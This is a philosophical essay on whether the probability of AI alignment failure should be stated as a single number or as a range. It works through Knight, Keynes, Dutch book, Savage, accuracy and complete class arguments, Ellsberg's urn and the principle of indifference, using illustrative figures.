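# Point Probabilities or Deep Uncertainty: How to Represent the Risk That AI Alignment Fails

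## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. People who study the risk from advanced AI often put a single percentage on the chance that this effort fails, then use that percentage to argue for a policy. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1920s about whether the kind of evidence available here can support a single percentage.

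Suppose two people have read the same papers and are asked for the probability that alignment fails. He says 10%. She says the evidence supports no single number. It rules out some answers, such as one in a million, but gives her no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 30%, and she thinks anyone who picks among them is making something up. He thinks she must have a number, whether or not she admits it, because she will eventually have to decide what to support, and her decision will treat the risk as large or small.

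They disagree about whether a rational person's confidence in a claim can be less definite than a number, and about how to act if it is. Someone can agree with her about belief and with him about action, as Keynes more or less did.

### Credence, probability and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, so his "10%" is a credence of 0.1. On the orthodox account, a rational person's credences form a probability function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lays out this account before turning to its rivals. A probability function assigns 0 to impossible claims and 1 to certain ones, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. Since he gives 10% to failure, he must therefore give 90% to success.

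On the same account, when he learns E, his new credence in X is his old credence in "X and E" divided by his old credence in E. It is often easier to use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. His 10% credence amounts to odds of 1 to 9. If a worrying test result is three times as probable in a world where alignment fails as in one where it succeeds, the odds become 3 to 9, and his credence rises to 25%.

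Credences affect policy through expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In an invented example, deploying a powerful system is worth +100 if alignment succeeds and −500 if it fails, and holding it back is worth 0. If the probability of failure is 10%, the expected utility of deploying is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so deploying is better. At 25% it is 75 − 125 = −50, so holding back is better. The two options are equal at one in six, and a range from 5% to 30% includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold.

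### Hard alignment and catastrophe are separate claims

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make highly capable AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, given the methods and time available. Difficulty is a matter of degree, so people can only assign a probability to a claim about it that is either true or false, such as "the methods available when such systems first appear will not be good enough".

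Even that claim is some way from "catastrophe happens". Alignment could be hard, and developers could notice and wait. It could be easy, and people could still do terrible things with obedient machines. The rules of probability connect the two claims like this:

p(catastrophe) = p(hard) × p(catastrophe if hard) + p(not hard) × p(catastrophe if not hard)

Suppose one researcher puts the probability that alignment is hard at 60%, the probability of catastrophe if it is hard at 15%, and the probability of catastrophe otherwise at 2%. Her overall estimate is 9.8%. A colleague who puts the first two at 12% and 70%, and keeps the third at 2%, gets 10.2%. Both will report "about 10%", although they disagree about almost everything that would guide research. A single figure for AI risk is therefore hard to interpret unless the person giving it says which claim it refers to. The clause about time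 matters too, because a policy of delay would change the probability being estimated.

### Randomness and ignorance

If a laboratory has tossed a coin many thousands of times and it lands heads half the time, the chance of heads is known and the only uncertainty left is the randomness of the next toss. If another coin is visibly bent and nobody has ever tossed it, there is also ignorance about the chance itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "risk" for prospects like the first coin's and "ambiguity" for those whose probabilities people know only partly or not at all.

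A believer in precise credences may well say that either coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on a single toss. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, he still says 50% for the measured coin. For the bent one, he now says 11/12, or about 92%, if he began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. He can therefore represent ignorance with ordinary probability. Someone who prefers ranges doubts that "every bias equally likely" described what she knew at the start, and would rather have given a range for the bent coin.

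Uncertainty about whether a given training method produces an AI system with the intended goals seems mostly like uncertainty about the bent coin. Luck plays some part, but the question mostly has a definite answer that people do not yet know.

### Knight and Keynes

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished risk from uncertainty while trying to explain why businesses make profits. If a champagne producer knows what share of his bottles will burst, he can include the breakage in his price as a cost. Knight sorted probabilities by their basis. One can calculate the chance of a six with a perfect die without ever throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance that a building burns down in this way, but an insurer can count fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because his situation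 is too close to unique to be grouped with similar cases, so he has only an estimate.

Knight proposed using "risk" for cases where the probability can be measured and "uncertainty" for cases where it can't. The second kind is now called Knightian uncertainty. The arrival of AI systems more capable than their makers is clearly closer to uncertainty than to risk in Knight's sense.

This does not mean that people should do without numbers, and Knight did not think they should. He insisted that the manufacturer does form a judgement of probability, and probably also a judgement of how far to trust it. He even held that when a decision concerns only a single instance, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He doubted that sensible people treat many of their decisions as isolated in this way, but he made an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or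 life at stake, which is roughly where a gamble on human survival would fall. He also thought that measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty differ only in degree, since probably no judgement is made without any basis of comparison. Knight's work therefore supports the claim that nobody can measure the probability of alignment failure, but it gives little support to the claim that nobody should act on an estimate of it.

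John Maynard Keynes published his *Treatise on Probability* in the same year, and his theory was the more radical of the two. He took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, and he denied that every such relation has a numerical value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts, he thought that people can rank some pairs of probabilities without being able to measure the gap between them, and cannot rank other pairs at all. His diagram shows several curves running from impossibility to certainty, and only points on the same curve are sure to be comparable. He gave the example of a walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds. Keynes held that rain might then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely.

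Keynes rejected completeness, the axiom that any two claims can be ranked as more likely, less likely or equally likely, and any two options as better, worse or equal. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, considers Keynes's non-numerical probabilities the most lasting contribution of the *Treatise*, above all to decision theory.

Later, Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied the idea to economic life. In his sense, the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention are uncertain, but a roulette wheel is not. "We simply do not know," he wrote, but he conceded that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had done the calculations.

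### From one number to missing possibilities

It helps to place the available positions on a scale, by how much structure the believer claims to have.

Precise credence sits at one end: a single number for each claim, and behind the numbers a single probability function. This is his view.

Imprecise credence replaces the single function with a set of them, called the credal set (some authors say "representor"). A standard image is a committee whose members all have precise opinions and equal rank. If the members' credences in failure run from 5% to 30%, their credences in success run from 70% to 95%. Each member updates on new evidence in the ordinary way. The test result that took him from 10% to 25% takes her range to roughly 14% to 56%, if all the members accept the same likelihood ratio. Her range has widened even though she has learned something. It still excludes many probabilities,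 so holding a range is a weaker stance than saying that no probability applies.

Deep uncertainty lies further along the scale. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as the condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. One analyst may model alignment as ordinary engineering, where failures show up early and people fix them. Another may model it as security against an adversary that hides its failures. Until they agree on a model, they have no agreed set of probability functions for a range to summarise. The category fits the scale a little awkwardly because it often describes a group, such as a panel or a ministry, whereas a credence is an individual's.

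Unawareness, at the far end, means not having thought of some relevant possibilities. A probability function covers a list of ways the world could be, and a possibility missing from the list gets no number, not even zero. Knight allowed for this when he mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call them errors of judgement. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* quotes the writer Violet Hour's comparison to someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules, what is in the deck, or what a card game is. Such a player would do better to ask what is going on than to assign probabilities to hands. For alignment, the missing possibility might be a way for training to go wrong that no one has yet described.

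A person need not take the same position on every question. She could be precise about the measured coin, imprecise about next year's AI systems, and aware that her list of dangers for later decades is incomplete.

### Four things that look like imprecision

People often say "I'm really uncertain about my number" and take themselves to have left the precise view. Usually they have not.

A forecaster may report a range even if her credence is a single number. The simplest case is rounding. If her considered credence is 40%, she may report "35% to 45%" because 40% sounds too exact or because she cannot identify her credence to the nearest percentage point.

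Someone with a probability distribution over an unknown frequency can also have a precise credence about the next case. Suppose an engineer thinks that some fixed share of training runs produces a system with the wrong goals, and that this share is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. He is very uncertain about the share, but his credence that the next run will go wrong is exactly 10%, the average of the two.

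Other credences would move easily with new evidence. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, imagined a spectator considering three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first are well matched, has never heard of either player in the second, and has heard that one player in the third is far better, but not which. She could give each player a 50% chance in all three. A tip about who is stronger would barely shift that number for the well-matched pair but would change it greatly for the lopsided one. Gärdenfors and Sahlin used the example to argue for a richer theory than a single probability, but someone who holds precise probabilities can accept everything in it, because two credences can both be 50% and differ in how easily evidence would change them.

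Experts on AI risk sometimes disagree widely, with one putting the risk at 2% and another at 50%. Each may still hold a sharp credence, so the range from 2% to 50% describes the group and not necessarily any member's state of mind.

According to *Should you go with your best guess?*, a person facing genuine deep uncertainty suspends judgement. Its main example is someone asking whether work towards a pause in AI development makes existential catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also come too early to help, or bind only the careful developers. After long thought, she cannot say that a pause is more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, but she does not find the two equally likely either.

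Suspended judgement and a 50–50 credence respond differently to slight new evidence. Suppose she gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter for a pause, and the count then rises to 40,000. If she had been exactly balanced, the extra signatures would tip her towards the pause. If she had suspended judgement, every function in her credal set would shift a little, but the functions would still differ on the sign. She need not be confused to suspend judgement. The philosopher Isaac Levi said that declining to give a number can be "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one.

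### Believing and choosing

She still has to vote, fund or build something, and the second half of the dispute is about how she should decide. Keynes thought that the probabilities were often missing and that practical people act as though they had them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted that a rational person may lack precise probabilities, but thought it legitimate to arrive at them by spreading credence evenly over the possibilities. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues more firmly against relying on precise figures. On its account, a figure she is forced to name need not be what she believes, and where her range leaves several options open, she can choose among them on other grounds, such as a moral duty.

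He will reply that the distinction makes no difference, because she picked an option and so weighed the risk somehow, and a sufficiently patient observer could work out the number from her choices. Several of the best-known arguments for precise credences similarly infer what a rational person must believe from how she bets or chooses.

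## Do Bayesian arguments show that every credence must be a single number?

Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have tried to prove that a rational person's degrees of belief form a probability function, which gives every claim exactly one number. If any of these proofs works as it stands, her range of 5% to 30% is an error, however thin the evidence about alignment is.

The proofs give good reason to think that a person's credences must fit together, so that nobody should give 30% to failure and 80% to success. That anyone must have one exact credence in failure is a further claim. Someone can accept the rules for combining probabilities and still ask why she needs a single set of probabilities.

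### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability could have a Dutch book made against them, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea into a systematic argument. The argument treats a credence as a fair price for a bet. If a trader's credence in a claim is 0.3, $0.30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.

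Suppose a trader pays $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if alignment fails, and $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader spends $1.10, gets back $1 and is certain to lose $0.10. The trader can also lose when the prices add up to less than $1. If the trader values the tickets at $0.30 and $0.60, a bookmaker can buy both from the trader for $0.90, and the trader will then owe $1 on one of them. The trader avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1. Conversely, if prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny proved this independently in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

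But to exploit the low prices, the bookmaker had to buy tickets from the trader at the price the trader would pay for them. De Finetti's theory allowed this by assuming that anyone unwilling to buy a ticket at a given price must be happy to sell it at that price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains. C. A. B. Smith questioned the assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley developed a full theory without it in 1991.

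Suppose a trader will pay at most $0.20 for a ticket on failure, will sell one for no less than $0.50, and will not trade at prices in between. A bookmaker who sells her a ticket for $0.20 and buys one from her for $0.50 loses $0.30, because the tickets cancel out. He also loses money if he sells her one ticket on failure and one on success. She will pay at most $0.50 for the success ticket, because buying it at that price has the same result as selling a failure ticket for $0.50. The two tickets therefore cost her at most $0.70, and together they pay $1.

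No other package of trades can guarantee her a loss either. If the probability of failure were 0.35, every ticket on failure that she buys would be worth more than she pays, and every one that she sells would be worth less than she receives. Each of her trades has a positive expected value at that probability, so any package of them does too. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

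Walley's approach still requires such a trader to accept any trade that is sure to gain and reject any that is sure to lose. If she accepts some trades, she must also accept their sum and any positive multiple of them. Her buying price for a ticket is then the lowest expected value that any probability function in some set assigns to it, so de Finetti's argument without one of its assumptions leads to a credal set. Her prices are compatible with several different sets, though, whereas de Finetti's determine exactly one probability function. For example, a set containing only 20% and 50% gives the same two prices for the ticket on failure as a set that also contains everything in between.

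Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, finds the same weak point in Joseph Halpern's more recent version of the theorem. Halpern assumes that people prefer bets that pay at least as much in every case, that their preferences are transitive, and that their preferences between packages of bets follow those between the individual bets. He also assumes what Bradley calls Complementarity, which requires a person faced with a bet and its exact opposite to find one of them at least as good as the other.

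Bradley uses an urn of 100 marbles to illustrate the problem. Thirty are red, and the rest are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. An extremely cautious bettor will pay nothing for a ticket on yellow or a ticket on blue, since there may be no marbles of that colour. Under Complementarity, refusing to pay $0.10 for a ticket on either colour commits her to paying $0.90 for a ticket against it. She is also happy to pay $0.60 for a ticket against red, which is worth $0.70. The three tickets cost $2.40. Whichever colour comes up, two of them pay $1 each, so she loses $0.40. She declined to bet on yellow because she knew too little, not because she thought it improbable, but under Complementarity her refusal counts as confidence that yellow will not come up.

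A defender of precision can require a person to name one price for each bet and let an opponent choose which side she takes. Her prices must then obey the rules of probability, or she can lose for certain. Bradley grants this but denies that the prices would show what she believes. An experimenter could also require her to quote either $0 or $1 for every ticket. To avoid a sure loss, she would have to quote prices as though she knew the truth about everything, but this wouldn't show that she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone must price a bet on a formula she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price between $0 and $1 exposes her to a sure loss, yet 50% may describe her evidence much better than certainty would.

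The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that if people may refuse bets, they can hold out for absurdly good odds, and their refusals tell us little about their beliefs. He argues that a single price for both sides of a bet is at least informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly sees some merit in this objection, since a wide gap between someone's buying and selling prices could come from stinginess as easily as from ignorance. But that is a reason to distrust betting prices as a measure of belief, including a single price that someone names because she has to.

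Adam Elga has argued that someone who leaves a gap between prices and considers offers one at a time can still turn down bets that together guarantee a profit.

### Savage's theorem and completeness

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences among actions, without relying on bets with a bookmaker. An action, in his sense, has an outcome for every way the world might be. Deploying a powerful system, for instance, has one outcome if alignment succeeds and another if it fails.

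According to Savage's axioms, a rational person can compare any two actions (completeness), and her preferences are transitive. If two actions have the same outcome in some states of the world, her preference between them depends only on the other states, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. Her preference between two outcomes does not change with the state in which she receives them. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do the same with any other prize. She prefers some outcomes to others. She can divide the world into events so improbable that changing the outcome in any one of them would not reverse a definite preference. A further technical axiom covers actions with infinitely many outcomes.

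Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Her preferences determine exactly one probability function, and they also determine her utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

The single number comes from completeness, the assumption that an agent comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can choose to win a holiday either if alignment fails or if a ball drawn from 100 numbered balls has a number from 1 to k. If the agent prefers to bet on failure when k is 9 or less, prefers the balls when k is 11 or more, and is indifferent when k is 10, then the agent's credence that alignment fails is 10%. A lottery with a million balls would give more decimal places, and completeness guarantees that the agent has an answer to every such comparison.

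She prefers to stake the holiday on failure when k is 4 or less, and on the balls when k is 31 or more. For values in between, she has no preference. Her answers are transitive and respect the sure-thing principle, so she violates only the completeness axiom.

It is hard to see why that should be irrational. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent, much as suspending judgement about a pause differs from having a 50–50 credence. Transitivity looks like a requirement on the preferences someone has, while completeness requires her to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many writers regard completeness as a structural assumption that makes the mathematics work.

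If she drops completeness, one can still fill in the gaps in her preferences in many ways without violating the other axioms. Savage's theorem then gives a probability function and a utility function for each completed set of preferences. Together, the probability functions form a credal set, in which the credences in failure run from 5% to 30%. This is Kaplan's proposal in outline, and Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce made similar ones. In 1995, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a representation theorem for incomplete preferences such as hers.

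Defenders of precision can make the weaker claim that completeness is an ideal. They may grant that nobody has a credence precise to six decimal places, but argue that a reasoner with unlimited computing power and perfect access to her own mind would, and that we should try to approximate her. Kaplan thinks this is the wrong ideal, because even a perfect reasoner may lack a precise credence if her evidence does not settle one, and thinking harder cannot supply the missing evidence. Savage's theorem cannot resolve this disagreement because it assumes completeness.

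Another objection, from *Should you go with your best guess?*, is that the probability function Savage's theorem supplies can fit a person's preferences without matching how plausible she thinks the possibilities are. In the earlier deployment example, success contributed 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the decision-maker's expected utility and failure contributed 0.1 × −500 = −50. Someone else might think failure is 50% likely, but care 1.8 times as much about what happens if alignment succeeds and only a fifth as much about what happens if it fails. For her, success contributes 0.5 × 180 = 90 and failure contributes 0.5 × −100 = −50. The two would make the same choice between any pair of actions, although she thinks failure is five times as likely as the decision-maker does.

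Savage's method excludes her by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. This assumption is harmless for bets about marbles but much less plausible for bets that alignment fails, because money may be worth very little to someone who collects it during a catastrophe. A low price for a ticket that pays if alignment fails could then reflect either a low credence in failure or an expectation that the money would be worth little.

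### Can a range be accurate?

Accuracy arguments compare credences with the truth, without relying on bets or preferences. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the value of its claim, so a lower score is better.

The trader who gave 0.30 to failure and 0.80 to success does badly by this measure too. Lowering both credences by 0.05 reduces the penalty whatever happens:

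| Credence in failure and in success | Penalty if alignment fails | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.80 | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

The improvement is small but certain, and geometry explains why it is always available. If we plot credence in failure on one axis and credence in success on the other, the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between them. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both ends. From a point already on the line, we can only get closer to one end by moving away from the other, so no alternative does better in both cases. Philosophers including Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have used results of this kind to argue, without mentioning money, that rational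 credences obey the rules of probability.

The Brier score has another useful property. Someone with credence p who reports q expects a penalty, on that one claim, of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. By her own lights, then, her actual credence is the best one to have. A score with this property is strictly proper, and most people who work on accuracy want one, because otherwise it would encourage people to abandon the credences they think right.

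So far the argument compares one precise set of credences with another. Judging a range requires a way to score ranges, and finding one is the most serious formal difficulty for her position. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no score consisting of a single real number can be strictly proper for imprecise credences. Miriam Schoenfield gave a simpler version in 2017. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the situation "bleak", even though it is sympathetic to ranges.

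The problem arises even with a single claim. Suppose someone's range of 5% to 30% is scored by its midpoint. She then gets the same penalties as a person with a credence of 17.5%, about 0.681 if alignment fails and 0.031 if it does not. If the score is instead the average penalty across the range, she gets about 0.686 and 0.036, which is worse in both cases. A different score could favour her, with penalties of, say, 0.67 and 0.03. Her range would then beat a credence of 17.5% in both cases, so nobody should ever have that credence, even about drawing a red ball from an urn where 175 of the 1,000 balls are red. If a score puts her ahead in one case and behind in the other, the same problem arises for some other precise credence, which will match the range, beat it in both cases or lose to it in both.

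If accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief good, and a single real number measures it, someone whose credence is a range has no reason to prefer it to the best precise alternative. In defense of imprecise credences, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler proposed a property weaker than strict propriety that scores for such credences can satisfy. Jennifer Carr and Jason Konek have each suggested ways to build scores of this kind. Ben Levinstein argues that the difficulty affects only someone whose state of belief is definitely a range. If it is indeterminate which precise credence a person has, her accuracy may be indeterminate too.

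The result also does not show which number she should adopt. Under a particular scoring rule, a credence of 17.5% may score the same as her range in every case, but 10% and 25% are also undominated, and anyone who already holds one of these credences will expect it to be the most accurate. She asked for a reason to prefer one number to the others, but accuracy alone gives her none until she has a credence from which to calculate expected accuracy. The accuracy results are still a stronger argument against ranges than the Dutch book, because they cast doubt on the value of imprecision itself. They would be stronger still if anyone had shown that evidence matters only as a means to a good score.

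### The complete class theorem

Bayesians also appeal to a theorem that Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s about strategies, which are plans that specify what to do after each thing one might learn. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Wald showed that, under certain technical conditions, every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for at least one probability function.

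The deployment example could also include a halfway option worth +20 if alignment succeeds and −300 if it fails. No probability of failure makes this option the best choice, because full deployment is better when that probability is below one in six and holding back is better when it is above. Deploying fully with a 60% chance, and otherwise holding back, dominates the halfway option, since it averages +60 if alignment succeeds and −300 if it fails.

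The theorem gives her a reason to avoid the halfway option but no reason to settle on a number, because each of the other two options is best for a wide range of probabilities. She can choose either one and satisfy the theorem without deciding which probability is right. *Should you go with your best guess?* is justified in saying that Dutch books and complete class theorems put only very weak constraints on degrees of belief.

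### Does every choice reveal a credence?

People who quote a probability of doom are more likely to argue that everyone has to act, and that acting amounts to betting, than to draw on Savage or Wald. *Knightian uncertainty* (Soares, 2014) states this view clearly. Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on AI risk, wrote a series of posts after talking with a friend who claimed to have uncertainty that no probability could capture.

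Soares says a Bayesian bet arises whenever someone has to make a decision. He thinks people misunderstand this and picture a con artist who knows something they don't, whose bet they sensibly refuse. But when a decision has to be made, "inaction is a choice", and so are stalling and gathering more information. For example, a government that cannot decide whether to stop a dangerous training run lets it go ahead in the meantime.

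He agrees with the other side that his credences are imprecise, that people should often expect surprises, and that many of them should widen their error bars, but he denies that any of this calls for a second kind of uncertainty. He can account for a fear of ruin by giving ruin a very low utility, and he can treat distrust of his estimate as additional uncertainty of the ordinary kind.

In practice, that last step means taking a weighted average of the candidate probabilities. If the two ends of her range get equal weight, the average is 17.5%, and if 5% gets four times the weight of 30%, it is 10%. She will ask where the weights come from. She had the same doubt about treating every bias of the bent coin as equally likely, as Bradley does about the mixtures of yellow and blue in the urn. Someone who has no reason to prefer 10% to 17.5% is unlikely to have a reason to prefer one set of weights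 to another.

Soares has a stronger case against very wide ranges. Suppose a tennis match is already over, and a trusted friend gives him a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if a player named Anabel won. He hasn't worked out whether the sentence is true. He could say that his credence should be either 0 or 1, but that he has no idea which. If he treated this as a range from 0 to 1 and judged every bet by its lowest expected value, he would refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in his favour.

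That would be absurd, and it should worry anyone who says that the probability of alignment failure could be "anything at all". But the range from 0 to 1 came from confusing what he would believe after solving the puzzle with what his present evidence supports. Her range is much narrower. Even if she judges bets as cautiously as he would in the tennis case, she will pay anything below $0.05 for a $1 ticket on failure (odds better than 19 to 1) and anything below $0.70 for a $1 ticket on success.

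Defenders of precision sometimes add that definite credences lead to better decisions. *Should you go with your best guess?* gives a good reply. If "better" means "higher in expected utility", calculating that expectation requires probabilities, and whether a person should have a single set of them is the question at issue. Testing people with precise and imprecise credences on sample problems raises the same difficulty, because someone must decide how likely each problem is to resemble the real one.

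Soares is right that she cannot avoid choosing, but her choice need not reveal a single number. Suppose she holds the system back in the original deployment decision. If she maximises expected utility and the outcomes have the values given in the example, her credence in failure is at least one in six, but it could be 20%, 60% or 95%. She might instead have a range of credences that includes 10% and have held back for another reason, such as a promise to the public.

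An observer could look for a single number behind her choices by varying the stakes and watching many more of them. This would work with him, since all his answers come from the same 10%, but her choices may fit no single number. Suppose she is undecided between funding a campaign for a pause in AI development and funding technical research. One day she picks the campaign, although the research comes with a small bonus. Another day, having learned nothing new, she picks the research, although the bonus is now attached to the campaign. Nobody with fixed values and one fixed set of precise credences would do both, because the first choice would mean strictly preferring the campaign and the second would mean strictly preferring the research. He may call this pattern irrational, but he needs another argument for that, because he can no longer say that her choices revealed a number.

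## Why might thin evidence call for a range of probabilities?

If no proof requires a single number, she is free to hold a range, but she hasn't yet given a reason to prefer one. He can fairly ask what anyone learns from her "5% to 30%" that they couldn't learn from his 10%. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley have given the best-known answer. They think a belief should reflect how much evidence there is as well as which way it leans, and that a single number reflects only which way it leans.

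### The stranger's bag

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against ranges but gives a simple example of their appeal. A stranger approaches someone in the street and pulls toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then travel-size toothpaste from a bag. How confident should the passer-by be that the next object will be toothpaste? Elga tries 54%, 91% and 18%, and none looks better than the others. Nobody has statistics on what such people carry, and the possible objects do not divide into equally likely cases as the faces of a die do. A natural answer is a range, such as 10% to 80%.

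Elga rejects this answer because he thinks it leads to bad choices, but he states the case for it carefully. The passer-by's evidence about the bag is thin, and it doesn't clearly support any particular probability. Even with unlimited computing power, someone with the same evidence would have nothing from which to calculate 54%. A lack of evidence alone isn't enough to cause this problem. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet a credence very close to 50% is clearly right.

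Levi declined to give a number in such cases because he thought any particular one would be arbitrary. Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Joyce gives the most detail on how to build a range. A person keeps every probability function that her evidence does not exclude, and the spread among them shows how much the evidence leaves open. On this view, her range of 5% to 30% for alignment failure means that her evidence rules out probabilities below 5% and above 30%.

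### How much evidence, and which way it leans

Keynes observed that new evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but either way it gives people a more substantial basis for their opinion. He called this the weight of argument. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase because lawyers use "weight of evidence" to mean how far the evidence favours one side.

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, describe an oddly shaped object that can land on side A or side B. Someone who knows nothing about how it falls might give A a probability of 50%. A trustworthy friend then reports that she has thrown it in 500 games and that it landed on A in half of them. On common assumptions, someone who uses a single probability stays at 50%, despite now knowing far more about the object. Someone who uses a range can start with a wide one and narrow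 it to around 50%.

He can reply that, as with the spectator's tennis matches, the difference lies in how easily new evidence would move his credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but notes that this difference cannot justify preferring to bet on the better-known object. A ticket on A has the same expected utility for him before and after the report, however easily his credence would move.

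One objection to precise credences is that they treat evidence as if it always determined exactly how confident to be. The philosopher Franz Huber expresses this objection by measuring how much the evidence leaves open. He adds the lowest credence someone's range allows in a claim to the lowest it allows in the claim's negation, then subtracts the total from 1. For someone whose lowest credences are 0.05 in a claim and 0.70 in its negation, the result is 1 − (0.05 + 0.70) = 0.25. For anyone with precise credences, it is always 0.

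A range of probabilities can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts, so its width is not a reliable measure of how little someone knows. If one witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally trustworthy witness reports that it favours tails, a person who listens to both has more evidence than before and perhaps a wider range. Both causes seem to be present in AI alignment, since nobody has observed the arrival of systems more capable than their makers, and experts who have read the same papers disagree. A person's range alone does not show how much of its width comes from each cause.

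### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard test of whether it is reasonable to prefer betting on the better-known object. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn from it, choosing first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
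|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose I over II because they know that 30 balls win under I, and IV over III because they know that 60 win under IV. No single probability function fits both choices. Let r, b and y be a person's credences in red, black and yellow. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so someone who maximises expected utility takes whichever bet is more likely to win. Choosing I over II then requires r > b. Choosing IV over III requires b + y > r + y, and subtracting y from both sides gives b > r, which contradicts r > b.

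The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so that outcome should not affect the choice. If yellow is ignored, the choice between III and IV is the same as the choice between I and II, so someone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

A credal set can make sense of the pattern. Every probability function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and yellow takes up the rest. Bet I wins with probability 1/3, and bet II with anything from 0 to 2/3. Bet III wins with anything from 1/3 to 1, and bet IV with exactly 2/3. Someone who compares the bets by their lowest probability of winning will choose I and IV. As Katie Steele notes, this explanation works only if the range is the person's actual state of belief. If she had an exact credence in black but could not tell what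 it was, one of her two choices would be a mistake.

The popularity of the usual choices doesn't show that they are rational, since many people also make the same mistakes in arithmetic. The credal set doesn't produce these choices by itself either. They depend on a cautious way of using it, and someone bolder could hold the same set and choose II and III. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the pattern without a credal set. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows something or has arranged something, so people learn to be suspicious. A suspicious bettor expects few black balls when offered a bet on black, and few yellow ones when offered a bet on red or yellow. She is applying a sensible habit to an urn whose contents nobody can change between the two offers. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than its fame suggests. Ellsberg's urn is good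 evidence that people treat known and unknown chances differently, but showing that they should requires a separate argument.

### Why not spread credence evenly?

He may say that the obvious solution to the urn is to treat black and yellow alike and give each a credence of 1/3. This follows from the principle of indifference: someone with no reason to think any of several possibilities more likely than another should give them equal credence. The principle would supply a precise credence even where evidence is very thin.

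Spreading credence evenly gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we spread credence evenly over side length, the probability that the next cube has sides of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But each face has an area of up to 4 square centimetres, and a side of 1 cm or less means an area of 1 square centimetre or less, so spreading credence evenly over area gives 1/4, and doing the same over volume gives 1/8. All three probabilities are for the same event, and ignorance about the factory gives no reason to prefer one of the measures.

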